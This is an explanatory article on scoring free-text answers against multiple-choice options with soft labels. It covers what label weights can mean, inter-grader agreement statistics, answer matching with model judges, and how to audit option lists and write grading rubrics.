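# Scoring free-text answers against multiple-choice options with soft labels

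## What a soft label is and what its numbers can mean

A soft label records how a free-text answer relates to a fixed list of options by giving each option a weight between 0 and 1. A hard label, which is more common, names exactly one option. Evaluators use both kinds to map free-text answers from people or language models onto categories, so they can count opinions or mark answers right or wrong.

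Suppose a questionnaire about conduct at work asks what respondents would do if they found a colleague's error in a report. The evaluator has four options: A (tell the manager at once), B (speak to the colleague first), C (say nothing) and N (none of these). One respondent, who may be a person or a model, writes: "I'd talk to her first and tell our manager if she didn't fix it." The hard label is B, since the respondent would talk to the colleague first. A soft label might be A 0.3, B 0.7, and 0 for C and N, which reflects the possible report to the manager that the hard label leaves out. The exact weights are debatable. Option A includes the words "at once", and this respondent would wait, so a strict reader could give A zero.

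The grader is the person, program or language model that assigns the label. A language model in this role is called a model judge. The rubric is the set of written instructions for assigning labels. A rubric for this question might specify whether a plan with two steps counts for the first step only. If the grader decides that an answer fits none of A, B and C, the grader abstains and the label is N.

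Evaluators use these labels on benchmarks with a key, meaning an option that counts as correct, and on questionnaires about opinions or values, which have no key. If the key here were B, the hard label would earn the full mark, and the soft label would earn 0.7 under the simplest scoring rule. On a questionnaire, evaluators total the labels for each option instead. The hard label would add 1 to the total for B, while the soft label would add 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B.

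Two studies show how model judges are now used with questionnaires. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort models' open answers into five ordered categories. Two people then labelled 100 of the answers, and the judge's label was two or more points away from either of theirs on only 4. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) had models answer 59 four-option questions from an American opinion survey as if in an interview, without showing them the options. A model judge then mapped each answer to an option. The study used free text because models that pick from a printed list tend to favour options by their position in it.

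Many such pipelines require a hard label. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a two-step method that uses a prompt to classify whether the statement expresses a preference for exactly one of the options. The answer about the colleague's error is hard to classify this way, because a grader can defend both "yes, B" and "no, it mentions two".

### Coding open answers before language models

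Survey researchers faced this problem long ago. *Open-Ended Questions* (Züll, 2016) defines an open-ended question as any survey question without a set of response options. In the early 1940s, two research divisions of the US government argued over whether to ask open or closed questions. Their director asked the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld for his opinion, and he recommended using both. Most large surveys later dropped open interviewing because of its cost, and people had to sort the answers to the open questions that remained.

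*Building Automated Survey Coders via Interactive Machine Learning* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2019) sets out the vocabulary of survey coding. The categories are codes, the list of them is a codebook, the people who apply them are coders, and the answers are verbatims. Some coding tasks allow only one code per answer. Others allow several, so a coder could already give the colleague answer both A and B, each in full. A soft label also records how much of each code the answer gets.

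By the 1950s researchers were also measuring whether coders agreed. Scott, then at the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, proposed a statistic for this in *Reliability of Content Analysis* (1955), and the institute lists a manual for coders from 1961. *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys* (Baburajan, de Abreu e Silva and Pereira, 2022) describes a routine that is still familiar, in which analysts identify themes and draw up a coding template, and coders refine it until they agree well enough. Software that learns from hand-coded examples arrived in about 2003. Language models now do some of the coding too, and *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which careful prompting brings the models close to the reliability of trained people.

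Two lessons from this older work apply here. *Classifying Open-Ended Reports* (2016) examined job descriptions from the US Current Population Survey that two coders had each coded, and found that longer descriptions were coded less reliably. Extra detail evidently gives coders more to disagree about, which is a problem for anyone grading the long answers that language models tend to write. Sorting answers into categories also always loses information. *How to Improve Coding for Open-Ended Survey Data*, which draws on the codebooks of the American National Election Studies (ANES), accepts the loss but holds that the researcher can control and shape it. The content analyst Klaus Krippendorff was harsher. In remarks that ANES transcribed, he said that survey statistics report what respondents said as "filtered, distorted, and generalized" by the analyst's categories. A soft label recovers a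 little of what a hard label loses, but it still can't record the condition in "if she didn't fix it".

### Four readings of 0.7

*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) defines a soft label as a probability distribution that models the disagreement among annotators. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) lists annotators' confidence and secondary labels (a grader's second choice), as well as label distributions, among the signals that researchers have used as soft labels. A weight of 0.7 on option B can mean at least four things, and an evaluator needs a different check for each to tell whether the 0.7 is any good.

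| Reading | What "B 0.7" means | Must the weights sum to 1? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of fit | The answer matches B well but not fully | No | Other graders rate the same answer on the same scale |
| Confidence | The grader gives B a 70% chance of being the right label | Yes, if one option is right | Count how many labels given at 0.7 prove right |
| Vote share | Seven graders in ten chose B | Yes, if each picks one | Put the same answer to a fresh sample of graders |
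| Partial credit | The answer earns 0.7 of the mark, the key being B | No | Compare the credit with marks that experts would give |

In the interpretation closest to ordinary speech, each number is a degree of fit. The grader takes the options one at a time and gives each a match score for how well the answer fits it. Match scores need not sum to 1. The colleague answer might score 0.90 for B and 0.39 for A, and dividing both by their total gives roughly 0.7 and 0.3. But an answer that fits every option poorly, with 0.35 for B and 0.15 for A, also comes out at 0.7 and 0.3. Rescaling match scores to sum to 1 hides whether the fit was strong or weak, so evaluators should keep the original scores.

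*Leveraging BART to Assess CS1 C++ Programming Assignments using Rubric-based Criteria* (2026) borrows the idea of a degree of membership from fuzzy logic, so that a mark of 90 becomes 0.6 of an A and 0.4 of a B. The stated hope is that such labels mirror how different human graders might approach one assignment. This would make the numbers the shares of graders who would choose each grade. Testing that would take several graders per assignment, because a formula applied to a single mark cannot show how graders differ.

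Fit and confidence are also easy to run together, since a grader who writes 0.7 may be describing the answer or describing their own doubt. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, separated the two by asking for both. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and social reasoning, and recruited 117 people. For each answer option the participants moved a slider from 0 to 100, and then moved a second slider to show how confident they were in that rating. Many ratings fell in the middle of the scale even though the benchmarks' own labels sat at the ends, and people were often highly confident in these middling ratings. One item asked how supportive the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was. The mean rating was 69 out of 100. On the fit reading that is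 close to our 0.7, and it means "moderately supportive". It does not mean that the participants were 69% sure. (The benchmark's key for the item was "unsupportive".)

Confidence, in the strict sense, is a grader's probability that a label is right. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collected such probabilities from individual people labelling images. When the researchers replaced the exact figures with an even split between each person's top two classes, the labels became less useful for training a classifier, so the figures carried information beyond the choice of the two classes. Checking confidence requires many labels and a way to decide which are right. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example that 90 of 100 predictions made with probability 0.9 should be correct. This is one form of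 calibration, which means that labels given weight p are right, or are what people choose, a fraction p of the time. The example assumes that a right label exists. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, which uses annotators' self-reported confidence, makes this assumption explicitly and tests on items where people agree strongly.

The vote share, which doesn't rely on that assumption, is the fraction of graders who chose each option for a given answer. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a collection of Yoruba texts labelled for sarcasm, takes the mean of three annotators' yes-or-no labels, so each text gets 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. About 84% of the texts got 0 or 1. A share of 0.7 is impossible with three graders. If seven out of ten graders choose an option, the share is still a rough measurement, with a standard error of about 0.14, and another ten graders drawn from the same population could easily split five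 to five. With a hundred graders, the standard error falls below 0.05. Baan and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how many annotations are enough, and that a single share can hide subgroups who answer differently.

A vote share also doesn't measure how sure each voter was. Ying and colleagues use the example of The Dress, a photograph that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold, with nearly everyone certain of their answer.

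Baan and colleagues trace much of the confusion between these two readings to how researchers explain calibration. Researchers often say that an event given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time, but the "event" can be either a person choosing that label or the model's own prediction being correct. The choice affects whether a grader counts as calibrated. Suppose there are 100 answers like the one about the colleague, and for each one exactly seven people in ten would choose B. A grader who gives B 0.7 every time matches the vote shares exactly. But if an evaluator runs a confidence check with the majority choice as the truth, B is correct on all 100 answers. Labels given at 0.7 are then right 100% of the time, and the evaluator would conclude that the grader is badly underconfident.

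Partial credit requires an answer key. *MATA* (2026), a system for answering questions about tables, gives an answer 1.0 if it matches the key exactly and otherwise scores the overlap in words with F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the key and the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. This is sensible for short factual answers but would be a poor choice for the colleague question, where "I would not speak to her first" scores 0.92 against "I would speak to her first" because the two share six words. Whether an answer deserves 0.7 depends on what the evaluator wants to reward, so the only outside check is the judgment of people who know the subject. MATA also uses the partial credits to train a small model and then treats that model's outputs as confidence scores, which changes what the numbers mean.

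### Measuring agreement between graders

Three of the four checks compare one set of labels with another, and researchers report the result with a few statistics. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same label. It is easy to understand but also easily inflated, because two graders who both say "fits" nearly every time will agree on nearly every item, even if neither has read the answers.

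Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 when the graders agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. The calculation of p_e assumes that each grader keeps their own overall proportions of labels but assigns them independently of the other grader.

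Suppose two graders each decide, for 100 answers, whether the answer fits option B.

| | Grader 2: fits | Grader 2: does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: fits | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Grader 1: does not fit | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 82 + 2 = 84 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 0.84. Each says "fits" 90% of the time. By chance, both would say "fits" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and "does not fit" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, which means they agree only slightly more often than chance would predict.

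The graders may still be useful, because kappa can be low when most of their agreements fall on one label. With the same 16 disagreements but 42 agreed "fits" and 42 agreed "does not fit", chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.68. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, found a similar imbalance in real data. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on "yes" for 52 dogs and "no" for 1, and disagreed on 7. Raw agreement was 0.88 and kappa 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the agreed cases and kept the 7 disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *AdversaBench* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with first naming this paradox of high agreement with low kappa, in 1990.

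Kowalska and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for each category. Agreement on a category is twice the number of items both graders put there, divided by the total number of times the two graders used it. In the worked case that gives 164/180, or 0.91, for "fits" and 4/20, or 0.20, for "does not fit". This is more useful than kappa alone because it shows that the graders disagree mainly about what counts as a bad fit. The low kappa reflects that disagreement about the rare category and is a poor guide to agreement on the common one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures for a similar reason, since one label often dominates in safety evaluations.

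Raw agreement and kappa can rank two studies in opposite orders. In one study that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites, a model judge and human experts had 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed on 7,763 commercial recommendations and found 95.1% agreement but a kappa of 0.29. Kappa was low because about 96% of the failures for each company's models were at the first stage, which put chance agreement at 93.0%.

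Verbal grades for kappa deserve little weight. *AdversaBench* calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate, while Landis and Koch, whose scale is widely used, call almost the same range substantial. Kowalska and colleagues consider all such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

Chance agreement does not explain every gap between raw agreement and kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, and found raw agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. The best judge had raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement would have to be about 0.69 for the chance correction alone to produce that gap. The paper describes the benchmark's three verdicts (first answer better, second better, tie) as balanced, which puts chance agreement nearer one third. Most of the difference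 probably arises because the raw figure leaves out every comparison that people had called a tie.

The choice of reference matters at least as much as the choice of statistic. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* also cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. When experts differ, an evaluator has to decide whether matching any of them is enough. That decision depends on each grader's response set, which is all the options the grader considers reasonable for the answer. Agreement also doesn't prove correctness. Norman and colleagues found two judges that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but still clearly favored answers in one position.

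Basic kappa is for two graders and unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of graders, skipped items, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two graders and unordered categories, it is nearly equal to kappa (0.12 in the worked case). Alpha is useful for soft labels because it can be calculated from the weights themselves. If disagreement is the square of the difference, graders who give B 0.7 and 0.6 disagree by 0.01, and those who give it 0.7 and 0.1 disagree by 0.36. Like kappa, alpha corrects for lopsided categories. When Pew Research Center (2020) checked its coding of open survey answers, one question had 96% agreement and an alpha of 0.77, and another had 92% agreement and an alpha of 0.87.

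Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, such as the rankings that two scoring methods give the same respondents. It is the number of pairs of respondents that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a small adjustment). Tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If two methods rank four models identically except for one swapped pair of neighbours, they agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so if a switch from hard to soft labels raised every model's score by ten points, tau between the old and new rankings would still be 1.

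## Preparing the questions and the options

Before anyone can label an answer, the evaluator has to decide whether respondents will see the options. Respondents who see the options pick one themselves, so no grader is needed. If the options are hidden, respondents write freely and a grader has to match each answer to an option. In a mixed design, respondents reason in free text, then see the options and choose one.

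### What respondents gain from seeing the options

A list of options contains information about the answer. A respondent who can't answer a question can still rule out the options that look wrong, work backwards from each one, or guess, which succeeds one time in k when there are k options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this gain for 27 language models on 15 benchmarks. They compared a model's accuracy with the options in view (A_MC) to its accuracy in free text (A_FT) and defined exploitation as

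E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k.

This is the same as subtracting the score expected from knowledge and blind guessing combined. A model that knows the answer to 60% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest should get 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, for a total of 70%. If it gets 80%, E is 0.10, and the ten extra correct answers per hundred questions come from using the options.

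Multiple choice stayed a good proxy for free-text performance when models reasoned step by step before seeing the options. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options did much better on multiple choice than in free text. Adding a "none of the above" option reduced this gain. Harder wrong options did not reliably reduce it, and for some models they increased it.

Some questions can be answered from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

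| Benchmark | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images, image also hidden) | 10% | 51% |

In one MMLU-Pro question about a change in entropy, the key is "0", the only one of the ten options without a unit. The same question shows how seeing the options can distort an answer. With the options visible, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated about 2.88 J/K, didn't find that value in the list and chose 3.2 J/K as the closest. In free text it answered 2.89 J/K, which is also wrong but is the value it calculated.

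A model may pick the right option without seeing the question because the options have a superficial flaw, or because it has worked out the question from them. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had three strong models answer from the options alone and also guess the question. When the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might pick the can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the question is about recycling, and so more or less answer the real question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only when the models picked the key but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, this cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Chandak and colleagues show how well a model can tell the options apart when trained to do so, while the *BenchMarker* figure estimates how often strong models succeed for a bad reason.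 A respondent who reconstructs the question from the options is still using help that a free-text respondent doesn't get.

The layout of the option list can also change a model's results. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about images, using 48 layouts that differed only in the option labels, the punctuation after them and the separators between options. On one dataset, one model's rank went from second-lowest to first, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 percentage points. They had already controlled for the order of the options.

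### What hiding the options costs

Hiding the options removes these problems but makes some questions unusable. "Which of the following is true?" cannot be answered without the list. Other questions still make sense, but the respondent can no longer tell how much detail to give. If the key is "Labrador", the answer "dog" is true but too general, while most graders would accept "Labrador" for the key "dog", even though it is more specific than necessary.

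The two research teams filtered MMLU-Pro for this problem in different ways. Raman and colleagues removed questions that contained phrases such as "which of the following" or did not end in a full stop or question mark, which left 7,130 of 12,032. Chandak and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rate each question from 1 to 10 on whether it could be answered without its options, and kept those rated 8 or higher, about 5,500. They then drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, for two people to check. Both people had to agree that a question was specific enough and had a single correct answer, and only 493 passed. An evaluator who relies on a model for this step should therefore have people check a sample.

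Filtering also changes what a benchmark measures. Questions with numerical answers are kept more often, so the filtered MMLU-Pro has a larger share of science and engineering questions and a much smaller share of law, psychology and history. A drop in a model's score after the switch to free text may partly reflect this new mix of subjects, unless the evaluator compares it with the multiple-choice score on the same remaining questions.

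### Answer matching

Once the questions can stand alone, the free-text answers need grading. In the method that Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the respondent sees only the question, and a second model compares the response with the reference answer. This is usually easier than judging correctness without a reference, which can be nearly as hard as solving the problem, because the matcher only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing. One exception is the task of drawing a network with a certain property, where checking the property can be easier than checking whether the drawing is equivalent to a reference drawing.

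Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on competition mathematics from the MATH benchmark, where a rule-based program can check whether an answer is right. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which works like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled proportions. If one grader marks 80% of answers correct and the other marks 60%, pi uses 70% for both. They preferred pi because, for the same raw agreement, kappa rises as a grader's overall proportions move away from the true proportions.

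| How the evaluator scored Qwen2.5-7B on MATH | Scott's pi with the rule-based program |
|---|---|
| Pick the option the model considers the likeliest continuation | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Ask the model about each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

About 85% of the errors under standard multiple choice came from marking the model right on questions it could not answer in free text. Asking about each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its pi was only 0.43. Comparing only the totals would have missed that this method was often wrong about which questions the model could answer.

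The harder test used questions with answers in ordinary language. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers gave each of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, 200 of the 800 questions. For GPQA-Diamond, all four models answered all 198 graduate-level science questions, producing 792 responses. Two of the researchers then graded independently, using web search and calculators. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the response matched the key, whether the question was specific enough to answer without options, and whether it had only one correct answer. Grading took about a minute per question for MMLU-Pro and five for GPQA-Diamond. Of the GPQA-Diamond questions, 126 passed the check.

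On both benchmarks, recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Even the small Qwen3-4B did nearly as well. Judges without the answer key did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. In more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors, they accepted a response that the human graders rejected.

This comparison somewhat favours matching, because the people also graded by comparing each response with the key. If a key is wrong, the human graders and the matcher will make the same mistake and still agree. The result supports using answer matching in place of people who mark against a key, but it is weaker evidence that the key is correct.

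The method also changed the rankings of 17 models. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on the filtered MMLU-Pro questions, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Several small commercial chat models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model got about 60%. Rankings hardly changed when the researchers used a different matcher. Answer matching generally cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when given options.

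Under the matcher's instructions, a response must contain at least as much information as the key and may be more specific, so the response "Labrador" matches the key "dog", but not the other way round. Numbers must be within 1%. A response may also add other correct answers, but the matcher must not assess correctness, so a response that names the key alongside a wrong alternative might pass. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could exploit this. A prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) could remedy this by having the grader first decide whether a response commits to one answer, offers several without choosing, or gives none. A response that starts with doubt and then settles on an answer counts as committed.

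Answer matching produces a hard label, either match or no match. It suits questions with one correct answer that people can phrase in many ways, and a soft label adds little for such questions. It doesn't directly apply to the question about the colleague's error, which has no answer key and requires a grader to compare the answer with every option.

### When there is no key

On opinion questionnaires, showing the options can lead respondents to state positions they would not otherwise have taken, even though there is no right answer to reveal. The standard evidence comes from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), which studied the Political Compass Test. This popular online questionnaire has 62 statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that had used the test on language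 models, 10 had instructed the models to pick exactly one option.

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models, all released in 2023. When they showed the options but did not require a choice, four of the models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant gave one to 75.8% of the statements. In the 100 invalid responses the researchers read, the model argued both sides in 63%, argued one side in 22%, and refused to answer in only 6%. Most of these responses therefore had content that the four options could not record.

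They then removed the options and asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write something that expressed an opinion, such as a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear stance. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human labels on 199 of 200 texts. Across ten wordings of each prompt, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with the same statements in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

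The options may not account for the whole difference, because writing a blog post is also a different task from stating an opinion. The one-way movement could reflect a tendency to agree in questionnaires, a tendency to disagree in essays, or both. Wording mattered even within the multiple-choice format, where GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 statements when the researchers rephrased the opening question, for example from "opinion" to "view". The models are now old, so these counts shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the comparison is worth repeating because it needs only a few dozen questions in both formats.

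In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a related shift. Their tool, ConflictScope, generates situations in which two values conflict and ranks a model's values by how it responds. Models favored protective values such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as user autonomy more, in open-ended responses than in multiple choice. An evaluator who wants to know how a model treats its users would get the wrong order of priorities from multiple-choice questions.

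Forced choice still has defenders. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the Political Compass Test because it allows consistent large-scale comparison, and cites work in which models lean the same way across several political questionnaires. It limits its conclusions to positions on that test. Forced choice is reasonable for comparing models under identical conditions, but it is a weak basis for claims about what a model would write without a list of options. Most research still uses such lists. Ma and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that simulate people with language models and found that 11 used any free text and only 4 relied mainly on it.

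### The case for repairing multiple choice

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, agree with much of this criticism but would keep the format where it fits. Some real tasks involve choosing between given answers, such as ranking search results or judging which of two responses is better. Multiple choice is also easy to score objectively, while open-ended grading is hard to reproduce and to extend to every subject. They too recommend hiding the options when testing whether a model can produce an answer.

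Balepur and colleagues take their fixes for multiple-choice tests from educational testing. They recommend that question writers follow published rules and produce the right and wrong options in the same way, so that style doesn't reveal the correct answer. A contrast set, which pairs two questions that have the same options but different correct answers, exposes respondents who ignore the question. Deducting marks for wrong answers and letting respondents abstain can discourage guessing. Respondents can also state their confidence in each option, so that no grader has to infer the soft label. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this would allow partial credit on subjective questions where more than one option is defensible.

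Repairs can add new faults, though. The *BenchMarker* audit used model judges to check 12 benchmarks against 19 rules for writing test questions, and it also examined revised versions of two well-known benchmarks. MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder MMLU, with extra wrong options written by a language model. According to the judges, the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the correct option is "zero". A model added "does not change" as a wrong option. Soft labels would not fix this question, because a grader who reads "it stays the same" could fairly give 0.5 to each of the two options, and a correct answer would earn only half a mark.

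Language models are not yet reliable enough to repair flawed questions alone. When Balepur and colleagues had three models rewrite flawed TruthfulQA questions, the share with two or more faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault. The best judge of writing faults had a kappa of 0.53 with human labels on these benchmarks. Its flags can help choose which questions to read first, but a person should make the decision.

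### Auditing the option set

The easiest way to find problems with a list of options is to try it on real answers. The evaluator gives the question without options to a few dozen respondents, ideally from the population being studied, and has two people independently sort the answers into the options. Answers they can't place, or place differently, show where the list may have problems. Survey researchers have long used open questions in pilot studies for this purpose.

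| Problem | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping options | For each pair, try to write one natural answer that fits both | Reword or split an option, or add detail to the question |
| Missing option | Read the answers that fit nothing and look for repeated ideas | Add an option if the idea is common |
| Options that differ only in degree | Check whether free answers reveal the degree | Merge the options, or ask about degree separately |
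| Options that refer to other options | Look for "all of the above", "both A and B" and similar | Replace them with labels for the options they refer to |
| No place for answers that fit nothing | Check whether graders have to pick an option | Give graders N |

Free answers can fall between options that seem to exclude each other. In the question about the colleague's error, nobody can both tell the manager at once (A) and speak to the colleague first (B). But the answer "I'd talk to her first and tell our manager if she didn't fix it" describes a sequence, and B covers only its first step. The evaluator could split B into "speak to the colleague and leave it there" and "speak to the colleague, then tell the manager if necessary". The answer would then have a clear hard label and wouldn't need a soft one.

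"If it was serious I'd go straight to our manager, otherwise I'd just tell her" is conditional in a different way. This respondent would do A in some cases and B in others, so splitting B doesn't help. The ambiguity comes from the question, which doesn't specify how serious the error is. If the question specified a wrong figure in a report due the next day, most such respondents would probably choose one option. If the evaluator wants to leave the severity open, the answer belongs partly to both options, and a soft label records that better than a hard one. Some answers fit both options without any condition, such as "I'd email her and copy in our manager".

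The pilot might also produce several answers like "I'd just correct it myself", which none of A, B and C covers. If graders can't choose N, they will probably put these answers under C, since the respondent tells nobody, and the total for "say nothing" will include people who would take action. One such answer in fifty can stay in N, but ten in fifty would justify a new option.

Options that differ only in degree are especially hard to tell apart in free text. Suppose the list also had "tell the manager within a day". Few respondents who write "I'd let our manager know" say how quickly, so graders would have to guess between that option and A. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling their free texts only as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, even though the questionnaire has two strengths of agreement and two of disagreement. Their free-text results therefore cannot show how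 strongly a model agreed or disagreed. An evaluator who needs the strength should ask for it in the question.

Options that refer to other options cause problems even in ordinary tests, and Balepur and colleagues note that guides to writing questions discourage "all of the above". With soft labels, such options are also redundant. If option D is "both A and B", one grader could give D 1.0 and another could give A 0.5 and B 0.5. These labels mean the same thing, but any agreement coefficient that treats the options as unrelated would count them as a disagreement. It is better to remove D and let graders give weight to A and B.

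Unlike the other options, N records that a grader abstained. Graders should nearly always have it, but whether respondents should see it is a separate decision. A visible "none of these" makes elimination less useful, but it can become a clue if it is always or never the correct answer. Raman and colleagues added one to questions with k options and made it correct in one question out of k, which is how often any other option would be correct by chance. They worded it as "no other option is correct" because they shuffled the options, so "above" would have made no sense. On a questionnaire, a visible N gives undecided respondents an option that fits, but it may also attract people who would have chosen A or B after a little thought.

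Graders should note why they chose N, since the same label can cover different kinds of answers. Röttger and colleagues' "neither" label, for example, included both refusals and texts that argued both sides. An evaluator has no basis for dividing weight between the options when the answer is a refusal, but could reasonably give each some weight when the answer argues both sides.

If a questionnaire is already in use, changing its options means the new totals can't be compared directly with the old ones. An evaluator who splits B can add the two parts together to compare them with earlier results, but adding totals can't correct for a change to the question itself. For a published questionnaire, it often makes sense to leave A, B and C as they are, give graders N, and write down how to treat each kind of answer that proved difficult in the pilot.

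## Writing the rubric

The rubric is based on the pilot's notes on difficult answers. Graders can place a clear answer like "I'd keep quiet" without instructions, but they need rules for answers that two careful people would label differently. They also need to know what the numbers mean.

### What a mapping rubric has to settle

The rubric should start by defining the weights, because their meaning determines how graders work. If the instruction is only to give "a score from 0 to 1", graders have to guess whether the evaluator wants a degree of fit or a confidence, and they may guess differently. The rubric should also state whether the weights must sum to 1. To collect vote shares, the evaluator should have each grader choose a single option. For partial credit, the rubric has to list what earns part of the mark.

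Most of the remaining rules concern particular kinds of answers. Here are two short rubrics for the question about the colleague's error, with the options A (tell the manager at once), B (speak to the colleague first), C (say nothing) and N (none of these). The first asks for the closest option:

> Choose the option closest to the answer and give it a weight of 1. Choose N only if the respondent does not answer the question.

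The second gives weight only to what the answer commits to:

> Give each of A, B and C a weight of 1 if the respondent says they would do it, 0.5 if they say they would do it only in some circumstances or would probably do it, and 0 otherwise. The weights need not sum to 1. If the respondent changes their mind, use their final position. Choose N if A, B and C all get 0, or if two statements contradict each other and the respondent withdraws neither. Note the reason for every N.

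| Kind of answer | Example | Closest option | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | "I'd talk to her first and tell our manager if she didn't fix it" | B | B 1 |
| Conditional | "If it was serious I'd go straight to our manager, otherwise I'd just tell her" | A or B | A 0.5, B 0.5 |
| Multiple | "I'd email her and copy in our manager" | A or B | A 1, B 1 |
| Hedged | "I'd probably have a word with her" | B | B 0.5 |
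| Contradictory | "I'd stay out of it. I'd tell our manager that morning" | A or C | N |
| Over-general | "I'd make sure it got fixed" | A or B | N |
| Not on the list | "I'd just correct it myself" | C | N |
| Refusal | "I'd rather not answer that" | N | N |

The first answer gets B under both rubrics. The soft label suggested for it at the start, A 0.3 and B 0.7, would need another instruction to divide the weight by how close the answer is to each option. Under the commitment rubric's strict reading, A gets no weight.

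The rubrics differ most on answers that the options cover badly. Only the refusal gets N under the first rubric, while four of the eight answers get N under the second. The first rubric also forces the grader to guess on four answers, and the resulting hard labels don't show that these were guesses. The first rubric makes sense if the evaluator wants to imitate a questionnaire in which respondents had to pick an option. The second is better for claims about what respondents said they would do.

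Requiring the weights to sum to 1 would hide both the strength of a match and the difference between choosing both options and choosing one conditionally. The respondent who emails both people would get A 0.5 and B 0.5, the same label as the one whose choice depends on how serious the error is. If each respondent should count once in the totals, the evaluator can rescale a copy of the weights afterwards.

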